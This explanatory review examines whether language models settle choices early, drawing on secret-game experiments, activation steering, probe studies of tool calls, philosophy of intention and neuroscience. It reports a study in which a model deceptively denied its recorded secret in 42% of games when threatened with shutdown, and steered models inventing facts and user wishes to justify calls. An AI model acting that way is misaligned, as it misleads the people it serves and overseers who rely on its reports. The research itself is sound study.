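A simulation compared an honest host, which fixes one of the 27,216 possible numbers at the start, with a host that fixes nothing. Before each reply, the second host randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier answers and replies as if that were the secret. The guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. In theory, games with the two hosts have the same distribution, so a player can't tell the hosts apart by their answers.

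Real assistants can do much worse. In each of five games in November 2026, ChatGPT Voice said it had picked a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the player guessed that number, it replied that only two digits were right.

Contradictions don't prove that the model made no choice, however. In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to silently pick an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still did so in 79% of games when the researchers told it the object at every step, and in 72.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. These figures suggest that most of the contradictions have some cause other than failing to keep the object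 in mind, although the researchers conclude that this failure is the main problem.

### When hidden reasoning makes the runs differ

A reasoning model may write "I'll take 4" in its hidden chain of thought before replying "DONE". In another run, sampling may produce "I'll take 9". Because the full texts differ, the model's states differ too, so each run can have its own choice. Shanahan and colleagues mention this remedy in a footnote.

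The choice lasts only if the service keeps the reasoning for later turns. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI's guidance describes discarding reasoning after each turn, though developers can choose to keep it. The interface removed it for earlier Claude models but keeps it by default for newer ones.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, measured how much this matters. Models hosted Hangman, in which a player guesses a secret word letter by letter, or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret. In the others they named five candidates that fitted the game so far and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had named in the first branch and had not given that secret away earlier. The table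 shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

Keeping the reasoning made a large difference in Hangman and a less reliable one in the illness game.

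Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't always answer consistently with a secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. Suppose two secrets fit the conversation, but the next question has a different correct answer for each. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so it gives the same distribution of replies, and those replies can't always be correct in both.

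The proof assumes that the secret could be either of two values while the text stays the same, so it covers only secrets that can vary between runs. An agent that answered every game as if the number were 7 would be consistent, and the player still wouldn't know the number until the questions narrowed it down.

A choice written in hidden reasoning can also disappear. When the researchers tried Hangman on Google's Gemini 3, the summary of its reasoning showed it selecting GALAXY. When the player then asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned from the word JUNGLE and said no. The model had made an early choice in that run, but the choice didn't guide its later answer.

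Reasoning can also produce a correct result without an early choice. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which the model is told to think of four numbers, then rearrange and remove them mentally. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. Models answering without reasoning succeeded in at most 26% of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150. But the researchers had scripted the model's replies before the final question, including the claim that it had thought of four numbers, so DeepSeek-R1 could write down any four numbers after that question and work through the trick from there.

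Whether a choice existed also affects what counts as a lie. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) copied games of twenty questions into parallel branches and asked about a different object in each. They counted a model as deceptive if it denied every object. Qwen-3-235B did so in 42% of games when threatened with shutdown for losing, and never without a threat or penalty. The model had to write down its selected object at every turn, so these denials contradicted a recorded choice. Without such a record, the same denials could come from a model that had never chosen anything. In experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected every candidate when its reasoning was discarded.

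### Consulting an earlier state

The models' reports of earlier choices described so far could all have come from rereading the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) offers evidence that a report can also depend on earlier activations. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They then replaced the reply with a random word and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

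Next, the researchers used steering to add the concept of the inserted word, such as "bread", to the model's activations over the original sentence. The visible text stayed the same, but the model's replies now often accepted the word as intended. They also included an invented reason why the word had come to mind, though in one example the model rejected its explanation as too strange and withdrew the claim.

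The researchers ran this test on 50 sentence-word pairs. To check that the effect depended on the matching concept, they compared it with the effect of adding an unrelated word's concept. Adding the matching concept after the inserted word, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. They also tested whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case steering had overwritten it.

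Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word significantly less often, but only when the researchers steered within a certain range of layers. The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. This ranking uses the best layer and steering strength for each model, so it shows what the models can do more than how often they consult earlier states in ordinary use.

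This result is consistent with the argument from identical text because the researchers changed the activations directly, which allowed two runs with the same text to have different states. The experiment shows that a model's later report can depend on that difference, which would be impossible if the model only reread the words.

It is less clear what information the model uses. It may use a stored prediction of the word it was about to produce, which the paper describes as a kind of intention. But steering towards "bread" could also make the model treat the whole sentence as being about bread, and it might then treat the word as fitting. The model's ability to copy the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out. The invented reasons also show that a model can detect something about its earlier state and still explain it falsely.

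Another experiment in the study shows that activations can carry a concept that the model doesn't write. The researchers asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The concept was stronger in the activations than when the researchers told the models not to think about it. In Opus 4.1 it faded by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the words produced. However, the prompt named the concept, whereas the secret-number game requires the model to pick the number itself.

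## What would make an early state an intention

In Anthropic's inserted-word experiment, a model's earlier activations affected whether it later accepted the inserted word as its own, and the researchers think the model may have consulted a kind of intention. Philosophers of action have debated what counts as an intention since the 1950s, almost always with people in mind, and most of them require more than a state that precedes an action and helps cause it.

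### Settling a question in advance

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from the fact that people make plans. They often decide what to do well before they do it, and sometimes they choose between options they find equally attractive. Choosing one of these doesn't require a new desire or belief, but it settles the question, so they can plan other things around their choice.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes what an intention does, using his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out some options. He plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and weighs only the taxi and the bus. When the time comes, an intention normally controls what he does. Until then it resists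 reconsideration, which Bratman treats as a defining feature of intentions.

An intention resists reconsideration only up to a point. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert must think again on learning that the theatre has burned down. If the tickets merely cost more than expected, most people will pay and go in, and they may do so even when reconsidering would have led them to switch to the concert. Bratman thinks this can be reasonable, since reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans.

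These features separate intentions from desires. A person can sensibly want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention because it needn't involve a commitment to act. Dispositions are broader still. Someone can be disposed to snap at colleagues when tired without planning to.

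If the model intended to call the weather service for the user asking about an umbrella in Lisbon, it would work out which city and date to send. It would also stop considering an answer from general knowledge of the climate, and a passing thought that Lisbon is usually dry wouldn't make it reconsider. A probe that predicts the call doesn't show whether the model does any of this. The early state in the rhyming experiment described earlier is a better candidate for an intention, because it seems to shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

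The philosopher Donald Davidson had a less demanding view of intention. He compared an intention for the future to an interim report, a judgement of what is desirable given what the person now knows. On that view, a model's current answer comes closer to being an intention. Bratman objects that the comparison hides the pressure to stick to a decision once it is made.

Bratman justifies that pressure by the limits of human thinking, and it isn't obvious how far that reasoning applies to language models. A model runs a forward pass for every token, using about the same compute whether or not it leads to a change of course. But reconsidering in a chain of thought takes extra tokens, and a model working through a long task has to keep its steps consistent. So a model might benefit from stable plans, which is a reason to look for them but not evidence that they exist.

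### The shopper and the detective

The sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can express a prediction or an intention. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) uses it to explain a distinction drawn by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A student predicting failure would justify the sentence with evidence, such as having failed every earlier exam in the course, while a student who intends to fail would give a reason for wanting to, such as annoying their parents. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) holds that a statement about one's own future expresses an intention when it makes sense to ask "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting.

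Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If both say butter but the man bought margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made a mistake in the record.

A probe's output is like the detective's list. If the probe predicts a call to the weather service and the model doesn't make one, the probe was wrong. For the prompt-final state to be like the shopper's list, the missing call would have to be, in some sense, the model's mistake. One sign of this would be that the model detects the omission and corrects it, as a shopper might go back for the butter.

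Asking "Why?" is a weaker test of intention for models than for people. Shkolnikov's models gave reasons for options that the sampler had drawn at random, so a plausible reason doesn't show that the model acted on it.

To find out what someone intends, Anscombe would look first at what they are doing. She argues that calling an action intentional doesn't report an extra feature that accompanied it, and that it is a mistake to locate the real intention in an inner event that sets off the movement. If she is right, reading a single activation state could not amount to finding an intention, however accurate the probe.

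Speaks isn't persuaded by an argument that readers might find in her book, which infers what intentions are from how we recognise them in other people. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. Most philosophers of action now treat intentions as mental states, so searching a model's early states for an intention isn't misguided from the start, though it does depend on a disputed view.

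### Partial intentions

Richard Holton introduced the philosophical notion of partial intention in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). According to Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Holton defines an intention as partial if it serves some end and the person also has one or more alternative intentions that serve the same end. This is different from having 60% of an intention, which is how someone might interpret a model's outcome probability of 0.6.

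Holton describes someone with badly overdue library books who plans to return them on the way home, but knows that they may cycle past the library without thinking. They could also renew the books online, but for that they need the laptop they would otherwise leave at work. So they pack both the books and the laptop. The two plans can't both succeed, but it is rational to have both, and each leads the person to pack something.

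A model that calls the weather service in 60 of 100 replies and answers from memory in the other 40 needn't have two partial intentions. In each reply, it may follow one course without preparing for the other. To have two partial intentions, it would have to prepare for both courses in a single reply, for example by drafting an answer from memory in case the service was down.

Archer and Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, doubt that even the library case needs partial intentions. Archer suggests that the person intends to try each plan. Ginet suggests that the person has two ordinary conditional intentions, to return the books if they remember and to renew them if they don't. On both accounts, the person still prepares for more than one possibility.

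*A Preface Paradox for Intention* defends a different theory, on which someone intends something to the degree that they have the dispositions typical of a full intention. On this theory, a model's state could be an intention to some degree. But these dispositions include sticking to the plan and looking for ways to carry it out, and their strength can differ widely from the probability of success. In one of Bratman's examples, a skilled video game player aims at a difficult target and doubts that the shot will hit. The player may be trying as hard as possible even though the chance of hitting is low.

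### When a pattern of behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett's view makes it easier for a machine to qualify as having intentions. He describes a strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this works reliably and across a wide range of behaviour, he says, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretivist.

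In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the patterns we describe as beliefs, desires and intentions persist despite physical variations that "might as well be considered random". Resampling could reveal such a pattern. Suppose we sample 100 replies, and in every one the model gets the Lisbon forecast, using different wording each time and trying a second service whenever the first returns an error. The description "it intends to get the forecast" would then hold across the random draws, and an interpretivist could accept it without examining the model's internals.

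Even for an interpretivist, a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model has an intention, because the probe doesn't predict by reasoning about what a rational agent would do. A similar classifier could predict a bridge's failure from sensor readings. Dennett's view is also of little help in deciding when an intention forms, because the pattern of behavior it relies on extends over many actions and doesn't belong to the state at any particular token.

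The standard objection comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that behaves like an intelligent person but only looks up stored replies to everything an examiner might say. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. They argue that language models are more than lookup tables. Still, anyone who accepts Block's point about intelligence will probably want to know how the model produces the weather call before describing it as intended.

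### A causal definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still have set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

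The formal version uses a causal model containing the agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's utility U, a number for how good the result is. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π̂ be an alternative. An agent following π intends the outcomes in a set Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed at the values π would have given it],

and no smaller set would do. The requirement of a smallest set keeps side effects like Alice's car out of Y. The full definition fixes the outcomes only in particular circumstances, and requires the smallest possible set of these too.

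Suppose the model in the Lisbon example acts as if it gained 10 points for a correct forecast and lost 1 for calling the service. Calling is then worth 9 and not calling is worth 0. If the forecast were going to appear anyway, not calling would be worth 10 and the model would have no reason to call, so it intends to get the forecast. The call also adds a line to a log file. If that line were going to appear anyway, not calling would still be worth 0 and the model would still call, so the log entry is a side effect.

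The definition excludes lucky results. In one of the paper's examples, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy got what they wanted but didn't intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever signal they sent.

A real system's utilities are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They tried this on GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 said they could chew the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended to get an ambulance to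 the user.

The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Any test that works by rewording a prompt has this problem, because the change can do more than guarantee an outcome. The behavioural definition is also very broad, as the researchers acknowledge. Taken literally, it would cover a thermostat that switches the heating off once the room is warm.

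Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts and do not cover intentions to do something later. So their test could show that a model called the weather service in order to get the forecast, but not that it had already formed this intention at the end of the prompt.

### Lunch, a loaded die and a coin

If a friend orders the soup at the same café nearly every day, you can predict today's order with 95% confidence at ten in the morning, before the friend has thought about lunch. The friend hasn't decided yet, so if a colleague suggests a Thai restaurant, the friend can say yes without changing any plan.

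At eleven the friend decides to have the soup, and so turns down the colleague's invitation. Your confidence that the friend will have the soup may rise only from 95% to 97%, but the friend now has an intention they didn't have before. A probe trained on the friend's brain at ten might predict the choice almost as accurately as one trained at eleven. High accuracy at an early point therefore can't show that the friend had decided by then.

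A loaded die lands on six in 90 of 100 rolls. An engineer can predict this by measuring where the weight sits, and can make another number likely by moving the weight, which is the physical equivalent of steering a model. So the weight's position causes the outcome as well as predicting it. But people wouldn't normally say that the die intends to land on six, because it takes no steps toward that result and doesn't correct its course if someone nudges the table. Steering experiments can show that a probe has found more than a correlate, but a model that passes them might still have no more of an intention than the die does.

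A person can also have an intention when their eventual choice is unpredictable. Someone who can't choose between a film and a play might decide to toss a coin. Just before the toss, each outcome has a probability of 0.5, and no examination of the person's brain could improve that prediction. They have still decided to follow the result. They look for a coin, hold off buying tickets, and won't toss again just because they dislike the result. These are the marks of an intention, in Bratman's sense, to follow the coin toss, but not of an intention to see either show in particular.

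A user might ask a model to pick a restaurant at random from a list. A probe used to predict which restaurant the model will name could fail completely even if the model had already settled on naming some restaurant and nothing would divert it. Researchers who find no early signal for one outcome have therefore learned only about that outcome. The model may have settled something else, and testing for that would require a probe with a different label.

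### What philosophers have said about language models

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) applies something close to Bratman's account to chatbots. Stone and Stojnić write that an agent that forms an intention commits itself to certain actions and outcomes, and from then on mostly considers options compatible with them, so it may miss a better one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains chatbots to produce text that scores well on a model of human preferences. They find it unclear whether this kind of deliberation involves "any kind of commitment to specific outcomes". They add that the scores attach to pieces of text, so nothing guarantees that the system will consistently favour conveying any particular proposition.

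Stone and Stojnić mainly want to show that chatbot output can be meaningful without intentions behind it, so they only need to raise doubt about whether models have intentions. Their argument would be incomplete as a case that models have none. Reinforcement learning describes how developers arrived at the model's weights, which leaves open what the model computes while writing a reply. Evolution favoured whatever left more offspring, and it produced an animal that makes plans and sticks to them. Training for high-scoring text could likewise produce internal states that work as plans, if plans help. They do consider models that reason step by step, but reply that the same preference scores still guide the choice of text. A written plan could still narrow later options, whatever caused the model to write it.

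Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, accepts that language models have intentions in a narrow sense. On this view, a model infers what kind of author probably produced the text so far, including the author's goals, and this inference shapes the text that follows. This inferred state works as an intention does in a person's writing, but it belongs to the simulated author, and different samples may simulate different authors.

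Andreas illustrates this with a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, trained on 10,000 artificial documents. Each document came from one of three types of author: believers in one set of propositions, believers in a different set, and people who believed everything in both. The network's samples matched the first type 31% of the time, the second 33% and the third 36%. By the fifth token of a document, a linear probe could identify the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type.

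The author type therefore wasn't fixed before the network wrote anything. Andreas says that a language model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs", and that it acquires one as tokens are sampled. The probe's 98% accuracy doesn't prove that the network had adopted a point of view either, because by the fifth token the result could partly reflect statements already in the document. A real prompt gives a model much more information than this network had at the start, so the prompt-final state may largely determine the choice of author. Even then, we wouldn't know whether that state resists contrary text or only reflects the text so far.

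Other philosophers allow that language models may have fuller attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. They treat stable dispositions to act as a separate requirement and find the evidence for them inconclusive. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss cases in which a model invents a name for something new. Intentions would explain how the name refers to anything, and an interpretivist could accept that explanation without supposing that the model is conscious. Neither paper tries to show that a model has a particular intention at a particular token, as a claim that it decided in advance would require.

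### Decoding decisions from the brain

Neuroscientists have faced the same inference for more than forty years. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that becomes visible when researchers average many movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, while the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person knew.

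Chun Siong Soon and colleagues found a longer gap in 2008. Their volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. Letters on a screen changed every half second, and the volunteers reported which one was showing when they decided. A classifier trained on activity near the front of the brain predicted the button about seven seconds before the reported decision, with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

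As with populations A and B, the accuracy alone fits more than one explanation. Every choice might have been a 60–40 lean, or one choice in five might have been fixed and perfectly readable and the rest unpredictable, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.6. The baseline is also a problem, because in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska ran a similar button task and predicted people's choices about as well from their previous choices alone. People are bad at choosing randomly, so the scanner may have picked up a habit of alternating buttons.

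Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene gave a different explanation of the readiness potential, also in 2012. In their model, activity x drifts according to

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The leak k pulls x back down, and ξ is random noise of strength c. A movement follows when x crosses a threshold. The push alone holds x just below the threshold, so the noise largely determines when x crosses it. If researchers line up many trials by the moment of movement and average backwards, they see a smooth rise because they have selected moments when the noise was rising. The rise looks like preparation for a decision already made, but in the model nothing settles the timing until shortly before the movement.

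The team tested this by interrupting the task with clicks at random times and having volunteers respond as fast as they could. The fastest responses tended to follow moments when brain activity had already drifted toward the readiness potential. The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, so the drift seems to bring a movement closer without being a decision to make it.

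In a 2016 study, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked for the moment when a movement becomes unavoidable. They trained a computer to recognise each volunteer's readiness potential. The volunteers then played a game in which they scored by pressing a button with a foot while a light was green. When the computer detected a coming movement, it turned the light red. Volunteers could still cancel if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the foot began to move. If it came later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before completing the press. So volunteers could still cancel a movement for much of the time that the readiness potential was predicting it.

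The lessons of these studies also apply to language models. Above-chance decoding didn't establish a decision in the brain, and researchers learned more by interrupting the process than by improving the classifier. The averaging problem arises in language models if a researcher gathers only the replies that ended in a tool call and averages the probability of a call at each preceding token. That average may climb smoothly even if each reply reached the call through a series of random draws that happened to favor it. Libet's volunteers also resemble the person with the coin, since they had decided in advance to move and left the timing to chance.

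The comparison fails because the classifiers distinguish different things. Soon's volunteers had the same instructions throughout, so the classifier had to find differences between trials in the same situation, whereas a probe on the prompt-final state can find only differences between prompts. Noise also enters in different places. In Schurger's model it is part of the brain activity that leads to the movement, but in a language model the sampler adds it after the forward pass. Researchers can therefore resample from exactly the same model state, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

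Language models also have no equivalent of the clock. Libet and Soon could ask people when they had made up their minds and check whether the brain activity came before that time, although such reports are unreliable. Shkolnikov's objection to later reports of a choice would apply to a model's answer to the same question.

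## Probes that recognise the prompt rather than a choice

Researchers who test a probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt have to compare different prompts, and prompts that lead to different outcomes usually differ in other ways too. For example, a prompt that leads to a tool call usually lists a tool that suits the request.

Suppose a model calls a tool when the prompt lists a suitable one and doesn't otherwise, with exceptions 5% of the time. A probe that detects only whether the list includes a suitable tool will predict the call with 95% accuracy. If half the prompts list a suitable tool and the exceptions are split evenly between the two halves, its AUROC will also be 0.95. The probe would score just as well if the model made its choice in the last line of its reasoning, because the list of tools is a confounder, a shared cause of both the model's state before generation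 and its later choice.

### What any reader could see

The model computes its prompt-final state from the prompt, so anything a probe finds there depends on the prompt, as the argument about p(x) assumed. The probe may have picked up something any competent reader would notice, or a tendency of this particular model. This distinction is more useful than asking whether the probe reads the prompt or the model. Given the question about an umbrella in Lisbon, one model might call the weather service and another might answer from general knowledge of the climate. A reader who knew neither model could see that the service was relevant, but not which model would call it.

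Some prompts leave the model little to decide. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which studies refusals, points out that a prompt may be so clear that the right decision is trivial, so an early prediction doesn't by itself show that the reasoning has failed. The same point applies to the story openings that Dong and colleagues used, some of which may suggest a particular animal to anyone, and to the answers that Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, predict from the last token before the reasoning.

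Probes for tool use also differ in what they predict. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether the model needs a tool and another, on the same hidden states, to predict whether it calls one. Only the second probe is relevant to claims about what the model decided. Its predictions correlated with the model's actions at 0.4 or higher (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) across many layers and positions.

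### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues make the best-known claim that models decide early whether to call a tool, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied two reasoning models with public weights, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and added some results for GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt contained a user's request and a possibly empty list of tool definitions. The researchers labelled each example by whether the model called a tool after writing its reasoning. They trained logistic regression probes on about every fourth layer at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

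They used two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Before the first reasoning token, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The AUROC dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched the model's action. Early agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B.

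The researchers conclude that models can make action decisions before visible reasoning begins. In the probe results, "decision" means a successful prediction. The study reports no outcome probabilities, so it doesn't show that the outcome was settled. Agreement of 80% would also mean that one prompt in five ended with the opposite reading. Two unrelated readings would agree on 50% of prompts if each predicted a call half the time, and on 58% if each predicted one 70% of the time.

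The researchers attribute the early dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it may instead come from a change in the kind of token the probe reads. Just before the reasoning, the probe always reads the same kind of token, because the chat format ends every prompt in the same way. Five per cent of the way through the reasoning, the probe may read any word, which could make the same information harder to find. Even if the signal at that word is weaker, the model hasn't lost the information, since later tokens can still draw on the state at the end of the prompt.

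### How the benchmarks combine prompts

The BFCL test combines two sets. In the Simple set, the prompt lists a tool that fits the request. In the Irrelevance set, none of the tools fits. For example, one user asks for the area of a triangle, and the prompt offers a body mass index calculator. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) note in *When2Call* that the tools in this set often have so little to do with the request that a model can easily detect the mismatch. A probe could also detect it, and so tell the two sets apart without any information about the model's choice.

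How much of the AUROC this explains depends on how often the models called a tool on each set of prompts. If they called one on 95% of the Simple prompts and 5% of the Irrelevance prompts, knowing only which set a prompt came from would give an AUROC of 0.95. If they called one on every Simple prompt and half the Irrelevance prompts, it would give 0.83. In tests by Ross and colleagues, two somewhat older models were closer to the second case. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly avoided calling a tool on only 51% of Irrelevance prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 40%. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report this rate for their models.

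When2Call should be harder, because Ross and colleagues designed its mismatches to be close. For example, a model with access to student records might be asked about the students' grades. But people wrote the questions where a tool call is the right response, and the benchmark leaves them unchanged. Another language model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote or rewrote the questions where the model should ask for missing details or admit that it can't help, so a probe might partly be detecting Mixtral's style. Also, 258 of the 3,652 test prompts list no tools.

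The two papers also describe this benchmark differently. Esakkiraja and colleagues say that about 57% of the examples are tool calls and 12% are direct answers. Ross and colleagues report that a tool call is correct for 35% and a direct answer for none. Esakkiraja and colleagues' figures may describe what the models did rather than what they should have done. If so, the models called tools on many prompts where they shouldn't have, and a probe that predicted those calls would be much better evidence of a model's own tendency.

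The study doesn't report the two checks that would settle this: a classifier trained on the text alone and a comparison among prompts of the same category. Text-only classifiers can do surprisingly well. In *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.93 at telling whether a prompt presents demographic information as relevant to a decision. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.82, and classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings reached 0.71 to 0.72. The researchers also trained on prompts from one generator and tested on prompts from another, which would be a good way to rule out Mixtral's style as the explanation in When2Call.

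### Flipping the call by steering

Esakkiraja and colleagues can reply that their probe does not merely recognise prompts, because the direction they found also changes what the model does. They steered the model with the difference between its average state at the end of prompts that led to a call and its average state at the end of prompts that did not. The table shows the percentage of 100 held-out prompts on which the strongest steering flipped the action.

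| Model and benchmark | No call to call | Call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79 | 58 |

With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-4B was harder to steer, and flipped on 18% to 29% of prompts.

As a control, the researchers used a direction of similar size that separates "true" from "false" answers on ProntoQA, a test of logical reasoning. It flipped no actions in any model or benchmark, so adding an arbitrary direction isn't enough to change the model's action. They report applying this direction during generation but don't say whether they also applied it to the prompt, so the control may not match the main experiment exactly.

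The researchers applied the tool-call direction both while the model processed the prompt and throughout decoding. A flip could therefore come from steering the reasoning as the model wrote it, or from steering the final choice itself. The experiment doesn't show that changing the prompt-final state alone would have flipped the action. The steering was also strong. Adding the difference between the average call and no-call states once would move the average no-call state to the average call state, but the researchers added 4 to 12 times that difference, and up to 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

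Steering does not rule out a prompt feature either. A direction that represented "one of these tools is suitable" would pass the same test, because adding it would make the model treat an unsuitable tool as suitable. One of the paper's examples fits this reading well. A user asks to hear "Baby Shark", and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. With steering, it generates reasoning that the volume function may be what the user wants and sets the volume to 100. Steering could have made the model decide to call the tool and then make up a justification, or misjudge the tool as suitable and then decide as usual.

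The researchers favour the view that the model makes excuses for the steered choice. They had two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered reply with the unsteered one and pick one of six descriptions of the change. On When2Call, the judges agreed on 58 of the replies in which Qwen3-4B switched to making a tool call. They judged that the model had invented facts, parameter values or user wishes in 53 of these, and had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it in the other 5. They also agreed on 27 replies in which Qwen3-4B switched away from a call on the same benchmark, and in 18 of these the main change was longer hedging.

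These results suggest that a model's written reasons can be a poor guide to why it acted, but they are weaker evidence that it decided early. When no listed tool suits the request, there is no good reason to call one, so a model that explains such a call is almost bound to invent something. Comparing these explanations with those the same models give for mistaken calls without steering would show how much invention steering adds. The judges also knew which reply the researchers had steered and in which direction.

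### Random labels

A probe's accuracy can also reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. The probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

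A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn almost any set of tags, its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that success on a random task must come from the probe alone. In that paper, a probe that looked highly selective by other measures still scored 74.48% on random tags. Activations usually identify the word, which helps with any labelling that depends only on the word.

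A more serious limitation is that random labels wouldn't expose the tool confound. Whether a suitable tool is available is a real pattern that carries over to new prompts. A probe that detected only this would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look highly selective.

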